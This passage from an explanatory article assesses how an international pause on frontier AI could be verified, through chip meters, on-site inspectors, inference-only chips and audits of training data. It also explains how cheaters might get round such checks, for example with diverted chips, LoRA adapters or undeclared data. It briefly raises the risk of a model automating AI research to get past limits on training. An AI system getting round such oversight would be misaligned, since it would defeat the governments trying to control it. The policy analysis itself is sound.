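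According to an estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Nobody can make the hardware tamper-proof against a state, so Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do.

Inspectors could use the tools that are ready now at large, declared data centres, but these tools can't show what happens in secret ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that monitoring is still worthwhile, because under most plausible agreements it would cover all the largest data centres, and a developer couldn't use a forbidden new method there.

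### Inspectors inside the companies

Human inspectors can notice things that power meters miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies. They could move around the premises and read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The inspectors would use monitoring systems the companies already run, so the plan needs little new technology.

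This is probably the best way to check limits on post-training. A reinforcement learning run may look from outside like a chatbot in use, but someone had to plan it, write the code and schedule the job. AI Frontiers expects inspectors could also verify a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

Inspections could leak secrets, because an inspector who can read the code can also learn the training recipe. A Chinese inspector at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, would have strong reason to share it with their own country. The domestic embedded evaluators Amodei wants would pose less of this risk, though a company might still control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Neither kind of inspector would see a project that the company or government ran somewhere else.

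### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", which would rely less on inspectors by changing the chips. Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday summarised the proposal in an article that appeared in Mint and, in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

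Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. Governments would register the existing chips and verify that nobody was training on them. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones.

An inference-only chip restricts operations that training needs. Training requires working backwards through a model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, whereas inference only runs forwards. Manufacturers could also build an approved model's parameters permanently into the chip. Few buyers want such chips now, because new models soon replace old ones, but a pause would remove that problem.

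The plan depends on only a few companies making advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best type of printing machine but still needs foreign components.

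Eichengreen and colleagues say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training gets more efficient. They argue that anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well past Astra, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, if each can verify that the other is pausing.

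As an exception, researchers could still use training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for declared work that others could inspect. The preserves would have to be small or closely watched, since one with 100,000 chips could train another Astra.

Eichengreen and colleagues concede that political patience may run out, that the pause may fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that the companies whose models everyone kept using could become privileged monopolists.

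### Can a chip be good at inference and useless for training?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and puts them one to four years away. Owners could probably repurpose some chips sold for inference for training without much effort, so those chips would not be useful in a pause. The new chips would have to be designed to be bad at training, and many people would try to get around the restriction.

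The Toronto startup Taalas has already made a chip, the HC1, with an 8-billion-parameter model built into it, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but no independent tests had been published when the article came out. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips.

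The HC1 also accepts LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that developers use for fine-tuning. Someone could train an adapter on another computer and load it onto the chip. So building parameters permanently into the chip doesn't prevent every kind of retraining unless the chip also rejects unapproved adapters.

Manufacturers are also further from a complete switch than the HC1 suggests. In 2026, several chip companies began splitting inference between specialised chips, which generate the answer, and chips such as ordinary GPUs, which process the prompt. GPUs can also train models, so the pause would need replacements for the prompt-processing chips too.

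### How long control over chips could last

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett at Mechanize) asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He identifies 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of chips, compute thresholds stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically unattainable. He considers four of the developments reversible, six difficult to reverse, and five almost impossible to reverse.

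He worries more about chips already sold than about new ones, which look considerably easier to track because so few factories make them. A count also has to be very thorough. If the world had 10 million training-capable chips and governments registered 98% of them, 200,000 would be missing, twice Fithian's minimum for Astra. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but Barnett notes that companies keep publishing better ways to train one model across distant sites.

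Algorithmic progress is one of the developments he thinks almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many chips it would take to repeat, in the same time, a run that needs 100,000 chips today:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 40,000 | 16,000 |
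| 1.5x | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2x | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3x | 410 | 2 |

If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the bottom of Barnett's range, the hardwired pause could not last a decade. At 1.5x a year it might, especially since someone cheating would want to surpass Astra, not just reproduce it. A pause should slow these gains, but nobody knows by how much. Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent models from improving themselves by training successors. Models could still do research on those chips, though, and Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make training methods much more efficient through inference alone. He thinks governments would need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

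The hardwired pause has an advantage over a pause that relies only on inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A and notes that compute keeps growing while everyone complies, so a secret project needs less and less time to train a better model. Suppose a cheat could divert 2% of a country's chips and would need five years to train a better model. If the country's computing power doubled every year, then after three years the same 2% could do it in seven and a half months. The time needed would not shrink this way if the new chips couldn't train models.

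Barnett is most worried about the case where a dangerous model already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters everywhere, so Barnett wants restrictions in place before such a model is built.

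Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because he thinks there are no clear points of no return. Ansari comes closest to giving a timescale, expecting a few firms to dominate chipmaking for about as long as it would take to develop and spread the meters. The best tools may therefore arrive just as they become less useful. Barnett recommends taking cheaper measures now, though none would stop anyone from training a model today. They include putting location tracking in new chips, steering small customers towards cloud services, and placing resident inspectors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations.

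States would also have to accept inspection. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American protection of allies has done more than the treaty to limit their spread. Three of the four never joined the treaty, so their weapons are little evidence of whether inspections catch cheating by members. But these cases show that a country can stay outside a treaty, which would matter more for AI if a few thousand chips became enough for the restricted training.

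### Why a data limit is harder to check

An auditor can learn a fair amount about training data from records of what a company bought, which pages its crawler collected, and which files went into each run. If the company registers a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training, the auditor can later check whether anyone has changed it. The auditor can also test the finished model. If it reproduces long passages of a book that isn't in the declared dataset, the declaration is probably false. Failure to reproduce the book shows very little, because models learn from most text without memorising it.

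A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. The company saves the parameters at regular intervals, and the auditor starts from one saved version, trains on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next saved version. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between saved versions, and the company used undeclared text in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 50 segments at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the auditor must repeat about 260, or roughly a quarter of the run. Chips also don't always produce the same result twice, so the auditor has to allow small differences, which could hide small amounts of undeclared data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says methods of verifying that a model was trained on particular data need more research before anyone can use them.

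Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the company had kept forbidden text out of its models, because part of the declared dataset might be the output of another model that had trained on that text. Proving that no hidden cluster exists is difficult too, but inspectors can at least compare the number of chips they have found with the number the factories made, whereas nobody can count the copies of a text.

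Auditors can more easily check data that has never left a secure computer, like the most hazardous virus data in Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, because the computer logs everyone who uses it. For ordinary text, auditors can check only the training runs they know about. A data limit therefore needs most of the same chip monitoring as a training limit, plus checks on the data.
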